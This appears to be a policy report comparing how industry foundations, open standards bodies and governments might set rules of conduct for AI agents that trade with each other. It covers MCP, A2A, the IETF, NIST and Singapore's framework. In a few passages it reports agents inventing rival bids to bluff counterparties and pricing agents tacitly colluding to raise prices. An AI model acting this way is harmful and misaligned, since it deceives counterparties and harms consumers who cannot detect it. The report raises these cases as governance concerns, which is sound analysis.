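The card networks can enforce their rules in ways that a software foundation can't. Mastercard's Agent Pay replaces the card number with a token tied to a particular agent, and Visa's protocol gives approved agents a signature that shops can check. Both companies' contracts with banks already determine who bears the loss when a cardholder disputes a payment. A shop that ignores a network's rules on agents could have to pay for agents' mistakes, which is a stronger reason to comply than a protocol's popularity.

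### Which protocols are merging and which compete

Companies are converging on shared protocols for basic communication. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A in August 2025, and A2A joined MCP at AAIF a year later. UCP can run over either A2A or MCP and can carry AP2's mandates. In Jones and Blount's example, a restaurant's agent uses MCP to check stock, A2A to deal with suppliers, UCP to place orders and AP2 to prove that it is authorised to pay.

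Competition is stronger over the sale itself. UCP and the Agentic Commerce Protocol both handle checkout, and AAIF hosts neither. Agentic AI Foundation's *Projects* lists ten projects, none of them for commerce or payments, although the foundation has a working group on commerce. The rivalry is only partial, since Stripe joined UCP's Tech Council in April 2026 with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce. But in October Meta and Sierra, a maker of customer-service agents, added another candidate, which PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026) describes as an open standard. David Mooter, an analyst at Forrester, told Branscombe that organisations are in a "land grab".

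PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) warns shops against waiting for a single standard to win, because one probably won't. That could change, as PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reported in late November that AI companies were working together on further protocols for agents.

The coordination game predicts roughly this pattern. Companies care little about which message format wins as long as there is one, so they merge their formats. They have more at stake at checkout, because whoever runs it can gain influence over the customer and the sale. Anyone can use UCP, but Google decides which shops can sell through Google's services. Rijo (2026), in *Canada and Australia face 2027 wait for Google's Merchant Center UCP hub*, reports that in the United States only shops selected by Google can choose between several kinds of checkout.

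The ten companies on UCP's Tech Council are Google, Shopify, Etsy, Target, Wayfair and the five that joined in April. Six more seats were still empty that month. Several members make shopping assistants, so they have some reason to look after buyers. But many sell goods or run marketplaces, and none is a consumer organisation. Sellers would therefore be better represented than shoppers if the council had to choose between the firm-offer rule and the confirmation rule.

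### How much conduct the protocols contain

In *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, Kang and Diponegoro (2026) examined five protocols in June for six functions that a group of agents would need to make decisions together: membership, structured debate, voting, a record of dissenting opinions, escalation to a human, and an audit trail that nobody can alter unnoticed. A protocol earned two points for full support of a function and one for partial support, for a maximum of 12.

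| Protocol | Main purpose | Functions it partly supports | Score out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MCP** | Connecting agents to tools | Audit | 1 |
| **A2A** | Delegating tasks | Membership | 1 |
| **IBM's Agent Communication Protocol** | Exchanging structured messages | Membership, debate | 2 |
| **Agent Network Protocol** | Routing messages between agents | None | 0 |
| **ERC-8004** | Recording agents' identity and reputation on the Ethereum blockchain | Membership, audit | 2 |

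None of the five protocols fully supported any function, and all lacked ways to vote, preserve dissent and escalate to a human. Kang and Diponegoro imagine five agents deciding whether a computer system meets legal requirements. A2A could carry a message in which one agent votes no, but it would not identify the message as a vote, count it, or keep the objection on record after that agent was outvoted.

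For agents that trade with strangers, these scores are less damning than they look, because a buyer and a seller don't vote on the price or have to preserve each other's dissent. Escalation and audit do matter to them, but Kang and Diponegoro's test for escalation is strict, requiring a protocol to define both when a decision goes to a human and how it gets there. MCP's advice that a human should be able to refuse a tool call doesn't pass, and neither does an A2A task that pauses for authorisation. Humans may therefore still be able to intervene despite the zeros for escalation, but an agent from another company can't learn from either protocol when its counterpart will stop and ask somebody.

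The study also leaves out payment, which Kang and Diponegoro regard as a separate layer. It therefore doesn't score AP2 or UCP, the protocols that go furthest in defining what an agent may commit to.

Some details in Kang and Diponegoro's study are out of date or wrong. They date Google's donation of A2A to the Linux Foundation to 2026, but the Linux Foundation (2025) announced the project on 23 June 2025, as did Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc (2025) of Google in *Google Cloud donates A2A to Linux Foundation*. A2A moved to AAIF in August 2026, after the study. Kang and Diponegoro also scored IBM's protocol separately, ten months after it had become part of A2A. They gave MCP its single point partly because it kept a record of each session, but the version published in July 2026 no longer has sessions.

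The main finding still counts against the protocols. Kang and Diponegoro found that nobody had proposed an extension to A2A for any of the six functions, and they thought that telling after "6+ months" of public use. But A2A had been public for about 14 months, which makes the lack of proposals more striking.

### The reply that protocols should be thin

The maintainers reply that they left these rules out on purpose. Jones and Blount argue that a general model of tasks can't contain every rule for commerce or finance, and that trying to include them all would make A2A harder to build and slower to improve. According to Futurum Group's *MCP Dev Summit 2026*, Soria Parra likewise wants other projects to handle identity and monitoring for MCP, and layers above MCP to handle governance.

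A2A does have a way to add rules of conduct. An agent card can list extensions and mark some as required, and two agents can't proceed unless both support the required ones. Tent suppliers could write an extension under which every quoted price stands until the end of the day. If Cascade required it, any buyer's agent that supports it would interpret Cascade's prices that way. The suppliers wouldn't need permission from Google or AAIF. Kang and Diponegoro accept that A2A could take on all six of their functions through extensions, though they think MCP is poorly suited to this because it divides the parties into clients and servers.

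Extensions could also bring back the problem that protocols were meant to solve. If Cascade requires one rule on offers and Summit another, buyers' agents have to support both, and dozens of such rules would again require a lot of separate work. To avoid that, one extension would have to become dominant, and whoever wrote it would then have set the rule for everyone. Keeping the core thin postpones the argument about who decides and moves it to the extensions, where fewer people may be watching.

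AAIF also shows few signs of writing such rules soon. David Nalley of Amazon, who chairs its governing board, told All Things Open that governance is where the foundation most needs help. *I Mapped Every MCP Working Group, Interest Group, And Extension* (Lane, 2026) reports that MCP's maintainers turned their Agents Working Group into an interest group on 16 October 2026. Interest groups mainly discuss problems, while working groups draft changes, so rules for agents' conduct will probably not enter MCP soon.

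### FIPA's attempt to specify meaning

An earlier generation of engineers tried to define what agents mean by their messages. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards group founded in 1996, created a language with about 20 types of message, including "inform", "request" and "propose". Kang and Diponegoro trace IBM's protocol back to it.

FIPA defined each type of message by the sender's state of mind. An agent could "inform" another of a statement only if it believed the statement and did not think the other already had a view on it. The computer scientist Munindar Singh objected in *Agent Communication Languages: Rethinking the Principles* (1998) that nobody could check whether agents followed such rules. An outsider can read an agent's messages but not its beliefs, and so can't tell an honest mistake from a breach of the rule. Checking is even harder with today's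 language models, because even their developers can't reliably establish what they believe. Singh wanted to define messages by the public commitments they create.

Some of FIPA's rules already worked like that. Under its Contract Net protocol, a buyer's agent asks for proposals by a deadline, and each seller's agent makes one or declines. A proposal binds the seller to deliver if the buyer accepts. This rule, which predates A2A by about two decades, would have protected the retailer whose tents went to somebody else.

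FIPA's language was nevertheless used mostly by researchers and in a few industrial systems. Its complicated definitions may well have put developers off, which supports the case for thin protocols. But few companies had agents to connect at the time, and ordinary web services met most of their needs, so even a simpler language might have failed. FIPA's experience is strong evidence against defining a message by what goes on inside an agent, but much weaker evidence against defining what the sender must do afterwards, as AP2 does when it requires a shop to honour the cart it signed.

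## The case for standards bodies with open procedures

If one company's extension to A2A becomes dominant, its rule on offers will bind buyers and sellers who had no say in it. Supporters of open standards bodies think rules that bind everyone's agents should come from a body that anyone can join, and that the people drafting a rule should have to answer objections before it takes effect. Their usual model is the IETF, which maintains most internet protocols.

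### Why settle for an imperfect rule-maker

In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) call private consensus standards a "second-best" way to govern AI. Their ideal rule-maker would answer to the public, understand the technology, adapt quickly and enforce its rules cheaply. No real institution can do all of this, because the aims conflict. Democratic checks take time, for instance, and the people who know most about AI often have a commercial interest in it. Mueller and Yoo therefore compare standards bodies with governments as they actually work, and conclude that standards bodies usually do better.

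One of the main arguments for standards bodies with open procedures is that people can reject a bad standard. Many expected Bluetooth to become the main way to connect devices to local networks, but Wi-Fi had better range and speed and won that market. A law requiring Bluetooth could have prevented this. People can also reject a standards body. In the 1990s Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, grew tired of the IETF's slow pace and "endless philosophical rat holes", and left with other browser developers to form the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C).

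Mueller and Yoo add that detailed standards help small companies most. A large retailer can pay specialists to work out how its agents should behave, while a small shop needs a published rule it can copy. Following a widely accepted standard can also help a company show in court that it took reasonable care.

The weakness is that nobody has to follow a voluntary standard. Companies readily adopt standards that make their products work together, but may ignore one that costs money and brings no quick benefit. Mueller and Yoo expect lawsuits, bad publicity and the threat of regulation to provide much of the pressure to comply. They argue that if companies moved to a lenient standards body while academics and civil society groups wrote a stricter standard elsewhere, the public would turn against those companies. That is plausible for a subject such as racial bias but less so for a rule on how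 long a quoted price stands, since people in Anthropic's Project Deal didn't notice when their agents got them worse prices.

Cihon (2019), in *Standards for AI Governance*, made an early case for setting AI standards through international bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). These bodies had already spread cybersecurity practices to nearly 160 countries. Their standards are voluntary, but treaties, government purchasing rules and customers can make them hard to avoid. Cihon also expected shared standards to help competing developers trust each other.

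Cihon warned that market forces alone would not spread standards for practices far removed from a sale, such as safety in basic research. Markets are more likely to spread standards for trading agents, because the other party is present when an agent keeps or breaks a rule. But Cihon found the leading AI organisations "conspicuously absent" from standards work, and a standard for agents would achieve little without the companies that build most of them.

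Mueller and Yoo mostly compare standards with government regulation, and they count industry consortia among the bodies that write standards, so none of this shows that the IETF would be a better place than AAIF to set agents' rules. Choosing between the two requires looking at how each makes decisions.

### How the IETF decides

Anyone can write a draft and submit it to the IETF. If enough people are interested, a working group takes it on and improves it, largely on a public mailing list. The IETF has no members, and people take part as individuals, although companies pay some of them to do so. When the chairs judge that the group has reached "rough consensus", a steering group of senior engineers reviews the draft and decides whether to publish it.

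Working groups decide by rough consensus rather than by voting. A chair may roughly gauge opinion by asking people in the room to hum for or against a proposal but, as Bucknall and colleagues explain, must also ensure that the group addresses objections. Pete Resnick's *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (2014) argues that a proposal with a hundred people in favour and five against may lack rough consensus if the five have found a flaw that nobody has answered. A proposal that only five people support may still have rough consensus if the hundred who oppose it are just repeating an objection that the group has already dealt with. In principle, then, a company gains little by filling the room with its employees.

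Suppose a developer of shopping assistants proposes to a working group that every quoted price should bind the seller for an hour. An airline's engineer objects that seats can sell out within seconds. The group can fix that, perhaps by letting sellers set a shorter period. But if a retailer objects only because it wants to stay free to withdraw its offers, the group has no flaw to fix, and its chairs have no good way to weigh sellers' interests against buyers'. The likely compromise is a standard field in which each seller states how long its price stands, if at all.

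This compromise would leave the choice to sellers, so it wouldn't settle who gets the better deal. It would still have saved the tent sale, because the retailer's agent would have known that Cascade's price wasn't binding and could have kept Summit's offer open. An open procedure may therefore work well for ending misunderstandings even when it can't resolve a conflict of interest.

A participant who thinks the group has ignored an objection can appeal to its chairs, then to the area director who supervises them, then to the steering group, and finally to the Internet Architecture Board, the IETF's senior technical body.

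Participants also have some control over who leads them. Each year the IETF draws ten people at random from volunteers who qualify, for example by having attended three of the last five meetings. These ten choose people for the leadership posts, most of which have two-year terms. No more than two of the ten may have the same employer. Even without that limit, a company that supplied a fifth of the volunteers would have less than a 1% chance of getting a majority. If 20 qualified participants sign a petition against a leader, the IETF forms another committee in the same way, and that committee can remove the leader by a three-quarters majority.

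### How the Agentic AI Foundation decides

AAIF gives organisations power according to their membership tier. According to Bucknall and colleagues, each of its eight platinum members appoints one person to the governing board. They are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the charter doesn't allow a ninth. The gold members share one seat, while silver and associate members have none.

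The Agentic AI Foundation had 305 members in October 2026, and under 3% of them held eight of the nine seats. It said then that its newest members would bring its work closer to the people who depend on agents. The new members included the Gates Foundation and the Royal Bank of Canada, which share one seat with the other gold members, and Mozilla, which became an associate member and has no seat.

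| | IETF | AAIF and MCP |
|---|---|---|
| **Who can take part** | Any individual | Anyone can contribute to MCP; organisations join AAIF in one of four tiers |
| **Who chooses the leaders** | Ten participants drawn at random | Each platinum member appoints its own representatives; MCP's leaders join by invitation |
| **How long leaders serve** | Usually two years | For life, in the case of MCP's two lead maintainers |
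| **How participants can remove a leader** | By petition, then a three-quarters vote of a randomly drawn committee | They can't |
| **Who can block a change to the rules** | Nobody alone, since changes need rough consensus | For three years, any platinum member that donated a project can veto changes to AAIF's charter |

Bucknall and colleagues name Anthropic, Block and OpenAI as the companies with this veto, which also covers new projects and any increase in the number of platinum members. Within MCP, the lead maintainers have the final say, and only they can propose changes to how MCP is run. One of them also chairs AAIF's technical committee, on which only platinum members have seats. Anthropic's donation of MCP to AAIF therefore changed who owned the protocol more than who controlled it.

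The Linux Foundation has set up other projects differently. Its Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which looks after software for running programs across many computers, gives silver members up to three board seats. It also has a separate advisory board for organisations that use the software but don't sell it. A similar board at AAIF could represent shops and consumer groups. PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building AI models, has a lead maintainer with the final say, as MCP does, but a large enough majority of its core maintainers can remove that person.

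Bucknall and colleagues worry that MCP's leaders could use these powers to favour their employers' products, or to refuse a feature because it would help a competitor, and that nobody outside the group could stop them. They don't accuse anyone of having done this.

### Speed, coherence and the freedom to leave

AAIF's defenders can reply that a small, stable group keeps a fast-growing protocol coherent. Such a group also works faster. Between November 2025 and July 2026, MCP's maintainers published two new versions, while engineers at the IETF were still debating what a group on agents should do. W3C's history also supports the defenders' reply, since Berners-Lee had the final say on its standards for many years and the web flourished.

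Bucknall and colleagues accept that concentrated control might help security, because leaders can push through an unpopular fix. They are less convinced that such control will be temporary. Of these arrangements, only the three-year veto has an end date, and the two people who hold power over MCP would have to initiate any decision to share it.

Another defence is that anyone unhappy with MCP can copy its code and carry on under different leadership, which programmers call forking. Berners-Lee's departure from the IETF shows that leaving can work, but he left when the web was small. A fork of MCP would have to attract many tool-makers and agent developers at once, and Bucknall and colleagues point out that many of the companies able to back one already support MCP through AAIF. Shoppers also cannot fork a protocol, even if its rules make their purchases more expensive.

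The IETF's critics say that large companies dominate it too. Companies can employ people to work on standards full-time, and a few companies' employees have proposed many of the main protocols. Bucknall and colleagues cite a finding that the most influential 10% of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of drafts from 2010 to 2019. Participation was therefore unequal, but the figure measures concentration among individuals, not the influence of any company. Critics have also described a confrontational culture that keeps non-profit organisations away. A consumer group can join a working group, but may have nobody with the time or expertise to follow it.

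So the IETF's advantage is smaller than its rules suggest, but it is still real, because participants who think a company has captured the leadership have a way to remove those leaders.

### Who has the right to decide

MCP's stewards often say it is becoming critical infrastructure. If they are right, its rules will affect many people who never chose them, which raises the question of what entitles a body to decide for others. To address this question of legitimacy, Bucknall and colleagues use a framework from the political scientists Fritz Scharpf and Vivien Schmidt. Input legitimacy depends on whether the people affected can influence decisions, throughput legitimacy on whether the process is open and accountable, and output legitimacy on whether the results serve those people.

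AAIF's cap on platinum members weakens its input legitimacy (how well it represents the people its decisions affect). MCP's public development helps its throughput legitimacy (how open and accountable its process is), but the lack of any way to remove its leaders hurts that accountability. The IETF does better on both, but a few thousand engineers can hardly represent billions of internet users.

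Few people mind who designed a message format, but judging whether a rule on when a price becomes binding is good overall requires deciding how much buyers' and sellers' interests each count. The objection to letting eight companies decide is therefore stronger for rules of conduct than for message formats. The objection to letting the IETF decide is also stronger, because knowing how networks work gives engineers no special right to divide money between buyers and sellers.

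### TCP/IP against OSI

In the 1980s, two sets of protocols competed to connect the world's computers. Engineers funded by the United States Department of Defense had developed TCP/IP, which still carries internet traffic. The Department's network, ARPANET, switched to it on 1 January 1983. The rival, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), came from ISO and the body that is now the standards arm of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU).

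TCP/IP's developers wrote software, tried it out and revised the specification as they learned. National delegations negotiated OSI over many years, aiming to complete the specification before anyone built it. OSI had the support of the European Community, national telephone administrations and large computer companies, including IBM.

OSI lost to TCP/IP anyway. Satisfying every delegation had made OSI so complex that companies struggled to build products that worked together, while TCP/IP was already spreading through universities. Bucknall and colleagues report that by the early 1990s many of OSI's own committees coordinated their work by email sent over TCP/IP. The growth of the web then made TCP/IP practically impossible to replace. A few parts of OSI survive, such as the format of the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity.

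The contest also shaped how the IETF governs itself. The historian Andrew Russell describes how, in 1992, the Internet Architecture Board proposed basing the next version of the Internet Protocol on one of OSI's protocols. Many IETF participants were furious that the board had acted without them. At that time, nobody could vote the board's members out. At the next IETF meeting, David Clark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology summed up the participants' creed as "rough consensus and running code". The board backed down. Participants then took away its power to approve standards and created the randomly drawn committee that chooses the IETF's leaders.

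OSI's failure is good evidence against writing a complete specification before anyone has tried it. If ISO or the ITU tried to settle every rule for agents now, they could easily repeat the mistake. OSI's failure is weaker evidence for leaving protocols to companies, because public money paid for TCP/IP, the Department of Defense required its own network to switch to it, and the IETF, which anyone could join, took over its development. TCP/IP also had a head start, so OSI might have lost even with a better procedure.

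The comparison is also limited because TCP/IP and OSI were both ways of moving data, and almost everyone gains from having one that works. Delegations that insist on their interests are a nuisance in designing a data format, but they could be more useful in settling a contested rule, such as when an offer becomes binding.

A company can also develop a convention first and hand it to an open body later. Netscape, an early browser company, created the encryption that protected online payments, and the IETF took it over and published its own version in 1999. MCP or A2A could be handed over in the same way, but their current leaders would have to accept that people outside their companies could overrule them.

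### What standards bodies are doing about agents

The IETF has been discussing agents since at least November 2025, when an informal meeting in Montreal drew 125 people in person and about as many online. IETF's *Agentic AI communications* (2026), a personal view by one of the organisers, argues that standards from a body like the IETF usually spread further than those of a single company. Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)* describes a session at the IETF's March 2026 meeting that was intended to map the many initiatives already under way.

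In July, engineers met in Vienna to decide whether to form a working group on agent communication. The draft minutes from the IETF (2026) record several non-binding polls. Participants favoured forming a group by 154 to 51, but rejected its proposed scope by 124 to 38. While 137 people offered to write or review documents, only 42 said they would implement the protocols, which is a poor sign for an organisation that values running code. The meeting ended with plans to revise the scope on a mailing list.

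The proposed protocol would sit beneath MCP and A2A and track a task's context as it passes between agents. For example, if a traveller told an agent to cancel a hotel but keep the flight, every agent involved would need that instruction. Santosh Pallagatti asked why users of MCP and A2A would rebuild on a new layer when both already handle context at scale. Jonathan Rosenberg, who had helped organise the Montreal meeting, thought MCP's difficulties with context showed why the new protocol was needed. Five days later, MCP's maintainers released the version that has no sessions.

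The proposal's presenters worked for Alibaba, China Mobile, Cisco, Huawei and Nokia. None came from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, although someone from MCP had suggested a change to the draft charter. Cihon's complaint about missing AI developers therefore still seems partly justified, and anyone who writes a standard without those developers would have to persuade them to adopt it later.

Narrower work has advanced further. In *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, Flanagan (2026) finds that the IETF and W3C directly duplicate each other's work less than one might expect.

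| Body or group | What it is working on | Connection to conduct |
|---|---|---|
| **IETF: OAuth and WIMSE** | Identity and permissions | Limits what an agent may access |
| **IETF: AIPREF** | Letting publishers state how AI may use their content | States a preference but doesn't enforce it |
| **IETF: Web Bot Auth** | Letting automated visitors prove who they are to websites | Supports a duty to identify oneself |
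| **IETF: AUDIT (proposed)** | Tracing what agents do for users across services | Could help show who broke a rule |
| **W3C's Credentials Community Group** | Discussing a framework for agents' identity and delegated authority | Could show whom an agent acts for |
| **ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission** | Terminology and management standards for AI in general | Covers organisations more than agents |
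| **Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE)** | Ethical design, purchasing and testing of AI | Covers design more than dealings between agents |
| **ITU** | Requirements and evaluation methods for agents | Covers the quality of an agent |

The W3C group's discussion is at an early stage. W3C's *[MINUTES] CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026) records that the company Vouched demonstrated a system in which an agent carries proof of what its user has authorised and leaves an audit trail. Vouched has given the specification to AAIF, among others, so the same proposal could develop in an open standards body and an industry foundation at once. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has its own initiative on agents, has also joined AAIF as an associate member.

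Of the IETF proposals, AUDIT comes closest to addressing agents' conduct. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, starts from the problem that agents are hard to hold accountable when they act for users across several services. If an agent promises tomatoes that never arrive, a reliable record could show who authorised the promise. The IETF discussed AUDIT in San Francisco in November 2026. But Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks what identifying agents means for the people they serve. Records that help expose a dishonest seller could also reveal every service a shopper's agent has used.

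### Whether an open body can write rules of conduct

Almost none of this work specifies how agents should treat each other. *Agentic AI Use Cases and Requirements* (Reddy, Sarker and Yao, 2026) concentrates on sessions, discovery, security and identity. The charter that participants discussed in Vienna excluded "AI agent behavioral security". Altanai Bisht objected that a protocol could at least carry signals that help applications detect misuse, such as fake calls. Another participant, Naveed Ihsanullah, pointed out that after sessions end and credentials expire, somebody still has to answer for what an agent did.

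But the IETF has written a successful rule of conduct before. In October 1986 the internet became so congested that data between two sites about 400 yards apart in Berkeley slowed from 32,000 bits per second to 40. The computer scientist Van Jacobson designed a remedy in which each computer starts sending slowly, speeds up gradually and slows sharply when data goes missing. A computer that breaks this rule can take more than its share of the connection, so senders don't always benefit from obeying it. In 1989 the IETF required computers on the internet to use Jacobson's method.

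Most computers complied, probably because the few organisations that wrote operating systems built the rule in and users had no reason to remove it. A few developers also supply most AI agents, so a good default could spread the same way. But those developers would have to agree to it, which is another reason their limited part in the IETF's work matters.

Jacobson's rule had advantages that some rules for agents would lack, though. Everyone suffered when the network collapsed, including those whose computers had sent too much data. But when an agent invents a rival bid to push a price down, its principal gains and the other side may never find out. An open standards body is therefore more likely to succeed with rules on identification, the expiry of offers and requests for human approval than with a rule against bluffing.

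## The case for rules set by governments

People who want governments to set agents' conventions point out that governments can enforce rules against firms that never agreed to them. A firm that profits from inventing rival bids can ignore a standards body's rule against it, but a court is harder to ignore. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corporation* (1952), the highest court in Massachusetts allowed a tenant to sue a landlord accused of making up a rival offer to get a higher rent, even though the landlord had never signed up to a code of conduct. Supporters of government rules also argue that private rule-makers have little reason to care about harm to outsiders.

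### Harm to people outside the deal

A convention can suit everyone who follows it and still be worse overall than an alternative. Suppose a retailer's agent and a courier's agent have to settle on a delivery time. Each firm gains 3 if both agents choose 4 a.m., when the roads are empty, 2 if both choose the afternoon, and nothing if they choose differently. A night delivery also wakes thirty neighbours, who lose 0.1 each. The total benefit is therefore 3 for a night delivery (6 for the firms minus 3 for the neighbours) and 4 for an afternoon one. Either time is stable once both agents expect it, but both firms prefer the night, and a working group of retailers and couriers would probably choose it too.

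Seb Krier's answer would be to let the neighbours' agents bargain. Switching to the afternoon costs the firms 2 and saves the neighbours 3, so both sides could gain from a deal. But someone must first decide whether the neighbours pay for quiet or the firms pay for noise. The neighbours also need advance notice of the delivery and agents of their own. Krier accepts that the law has to settle who pays, and it may have to help with the other two.

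The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation involving AI, published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025), which divides failures among agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination and conflict often hurt the agents' own principals, who then have a reason to fix the problem. Collusion can serve the principals very well while harming others. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives the example of pricing agents from different organisations that watch each other's prices and converge on higher ones without being told to collude. The firms have no reason to complain, and their customers may never find out.

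Outsiders also can't punish a firm by taking their business elsewhere. A buyer can avoid a seller known for withdrawing its offers, but the neighbours aren't the courier's customers. Even a buyer won't know to avoid a seller whose bluffs it never detects.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) that governments should build the institutions that produce and apply rules, as well as write rules themselves. Hadfield's proposals include a system for registering and identifying autonomous agents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), which Hadfield wrote with Alan Chan and others, describes shared systems, external to the agents, that attribute actions to particular agents and their users, shape how agents interact, and detect and remedy harm.

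Companies could build most of this without being told to. But a firm whose agents cause trouble benefits from their anonymity, so a voluntary register would probably miss the agents that victims most need to trace.

### What contract law already settles

Governments decided long ago when an offer binds. Nearly every US state has adopted a uniform law from 1999 under which two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no human knew what they were doing. The retailer that lost its tents to another buyer could therefore take Cascade to court, but its chances would depend on the country. For sales of goods between businesses, the main rules are roughly these:

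| | Can a seller withdraw an ordinary offer before the buyer accepts? | What if the seller promised to keep it open until the evening? |
|---|---|---|
| **Germany** | Usually not while a reply could still be expected, unless the seller ruled out being bound | No |
| **England** | Yes | Yes, unless the buyer gave something in return for the promise |
| **Most US states** | Yes | Not if the seller is a merchant and made the promise in a signed record |
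| **China** | Yes | No |
| **UN convention on international sales** | Yes | No |

A court would first have to decide whether Cascade's message was an offer. Cascade's developer didn't mean it as one, but courts generally ask how a reasonable recipient would have understood the message. This test suits AI agents well because a judge can read the message but can't check an agent's beliefs, which FIPA's definitions relied on.

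Contract law mostly works after the fact, but the retailer's agent had to determine within seconds whether it could safely turn Summit away. A lawsuit could also easily cost more than the 100 tents, which were worth $9,168. Contract law gives firms a default rule and the threat of a lawsuit, but their agents still need a way to tell each other which rule they are following.

### NIST's meetings and voluntary guidelines

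When governments deal with AI agents specifically, they have mostly used their milder powers, such as bringing companies together. On 17 February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on agents through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three pillars:

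1. Helping industry develop standards, and keeping the United States in the lead in international standards bodies.
2. Supporting open-source protocols that their own communities develop and maintain.
3. Researching agents' security and identity.

According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the first pillar involves holding technical meetings, looking for gaps and writing voluntary guidelines. Under the second, the National Science Foundation funds work on the security of open-source protocols. The third includes studying how agents can prove who they are to people and to each other.

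CAISI's acting director defended this light approach at a summit in India three days after the launch, on a panel with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. According to Digital Watch's *U.S. AI Standards Shaping the Future of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the director said brake lights are red because the car industry agreed on a colour with NIST's help, not because of a government mandate. But US federal safety rules have required red brake lights since the late 1960s. Even if the industry chose the colour, carmakers can't legally use another, so the example supports binding rules at least as well as voluntary ones.

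NIST has since published a summary of the comments CAISI received on agents' security. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found wide agreement that agents bring new threats and that these are holding back adoption. Commenters wanted the government to offer guidance, help firms share information and promote standards. The most common request was to extend NIST's existing frameworks instead of creating a new regime, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). Amazon and Microsoft, which have an obvious interest in familiar rules, were among those who asked for this, but so was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a university think tank.

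NIST's other main project concerns identity. In the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how an agent should prove its authority for a particular action, how to link that authority to a human, and how to keep records that nobody can secretly alter. Common answers to these questions would help any two agents that meet. But the project covers agents inside a company, which can control both the agents and the systems they use. The paper states that external agents from untrusted sources "will not be addressed" at first, which leaves out the case in which rival firms most need a convention.

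The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* describes one request, for a standard way to bind an agent to the human who authorised it. Websites' existing defences are mostly meant to block automated visitors and can't recognise one that has a customer's permission.

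NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post that draws on the responses, acknowledges this problem. People often give an agent their own password, so a shop may be unable to tell the agent from the customer. NIST's engineers think shoppers will keep doing this until the secure method is also easy. A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October. Even so, the NIST centre that runs the project (NCCoE) still lists its status as "Soliciting Comments" on the project's web page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which leaves the scope undecided.

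NIST's guidelines are voluntary, but firms may still feel pressure to follow them. The law firm Pillsbury points out that they often influence what regulators expect and what large customers demand from suppliers. A bank could, for instance, refuse to buy from a firm whose agents don't identify themselves in the way NIST recommends. But this pressure would apply only to identity and permissions. The initiative so far doesn't address when an offer is binding, whether an agent may bluff, or which of two agents should yield.

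Washington's other recent measures don't fill this gap. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies would form safety teams and hire outside auditors under September's voluntary White House accord, but these steps don't settle how agents should treat each other. The three main bills in Congress, as the news site Transformer described them that month, don't settle it either, although one discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

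### Singapore's guidance for companies

Singapore has gone further than NIST by telling companies what to do. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's digital ministry, calls IMDA's framework the world's first comprehensive guide of its kind. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* says the framework is voluntary, but companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

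Several of IMDA's recommendations would help when agents from different firms meet:

- Each agent should have a unique identity that others can verify cryptographically, linked to a supervising agent, a person or a department.
- Records should show whether the agent was acting independently or for a particular user.
- Users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves.
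- A human should approve actions that are irreversible or involve high stakes, such as payments.

The last recommendation leaves companies a lot of room. IMDA describes how Dayos, a business-software company, divides its internal IT requests into three groups. An agent handles the simplest 60%, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a solution that an engineer must approve, and it doesn't touch the riskiest 10%. The bank OCBC is more cautious with its reports on where customers' wealth comes from. Its agents draft the reports but make no decisions. Both arrangements are sensible, and IMDA presents them as good examples. So a seller that knows its customer follows IMDA's guidance still can't tell whether a "yes" from the customer's agent is final.

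IMDA wrote the framework for a company managing its own agents. It warns that agents with different aims can come into conflict, and that outcomes become harder to predict and test when agents from several organisations interact. Its advice on outside parties mainly concerns a company's suppliers, such as what to put in a contract and what information to demand, but a contract with a supplier doesn't bind the other parties that the company's agents meet online.

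Singapore is now considering shared systems for verifying AI agents. AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reports that in November Tin Pei Ling, a member of parliament, proposed a national registry where anyone could check an agent's identity and mandate, an idea close to Hadfield's. Jasmin Lau, a minister, supported the aim but preferred to build on emerging standards first and decide later whether a registry was necessary. Meanwhile, the country's financial regulator is developing a system to check an agent's identity and authority before a transaction goes through. IMDA is also exploring with Google, Cloudflare and others whether the Domain Name System, which matches website names to their addresses, could help verify agents.

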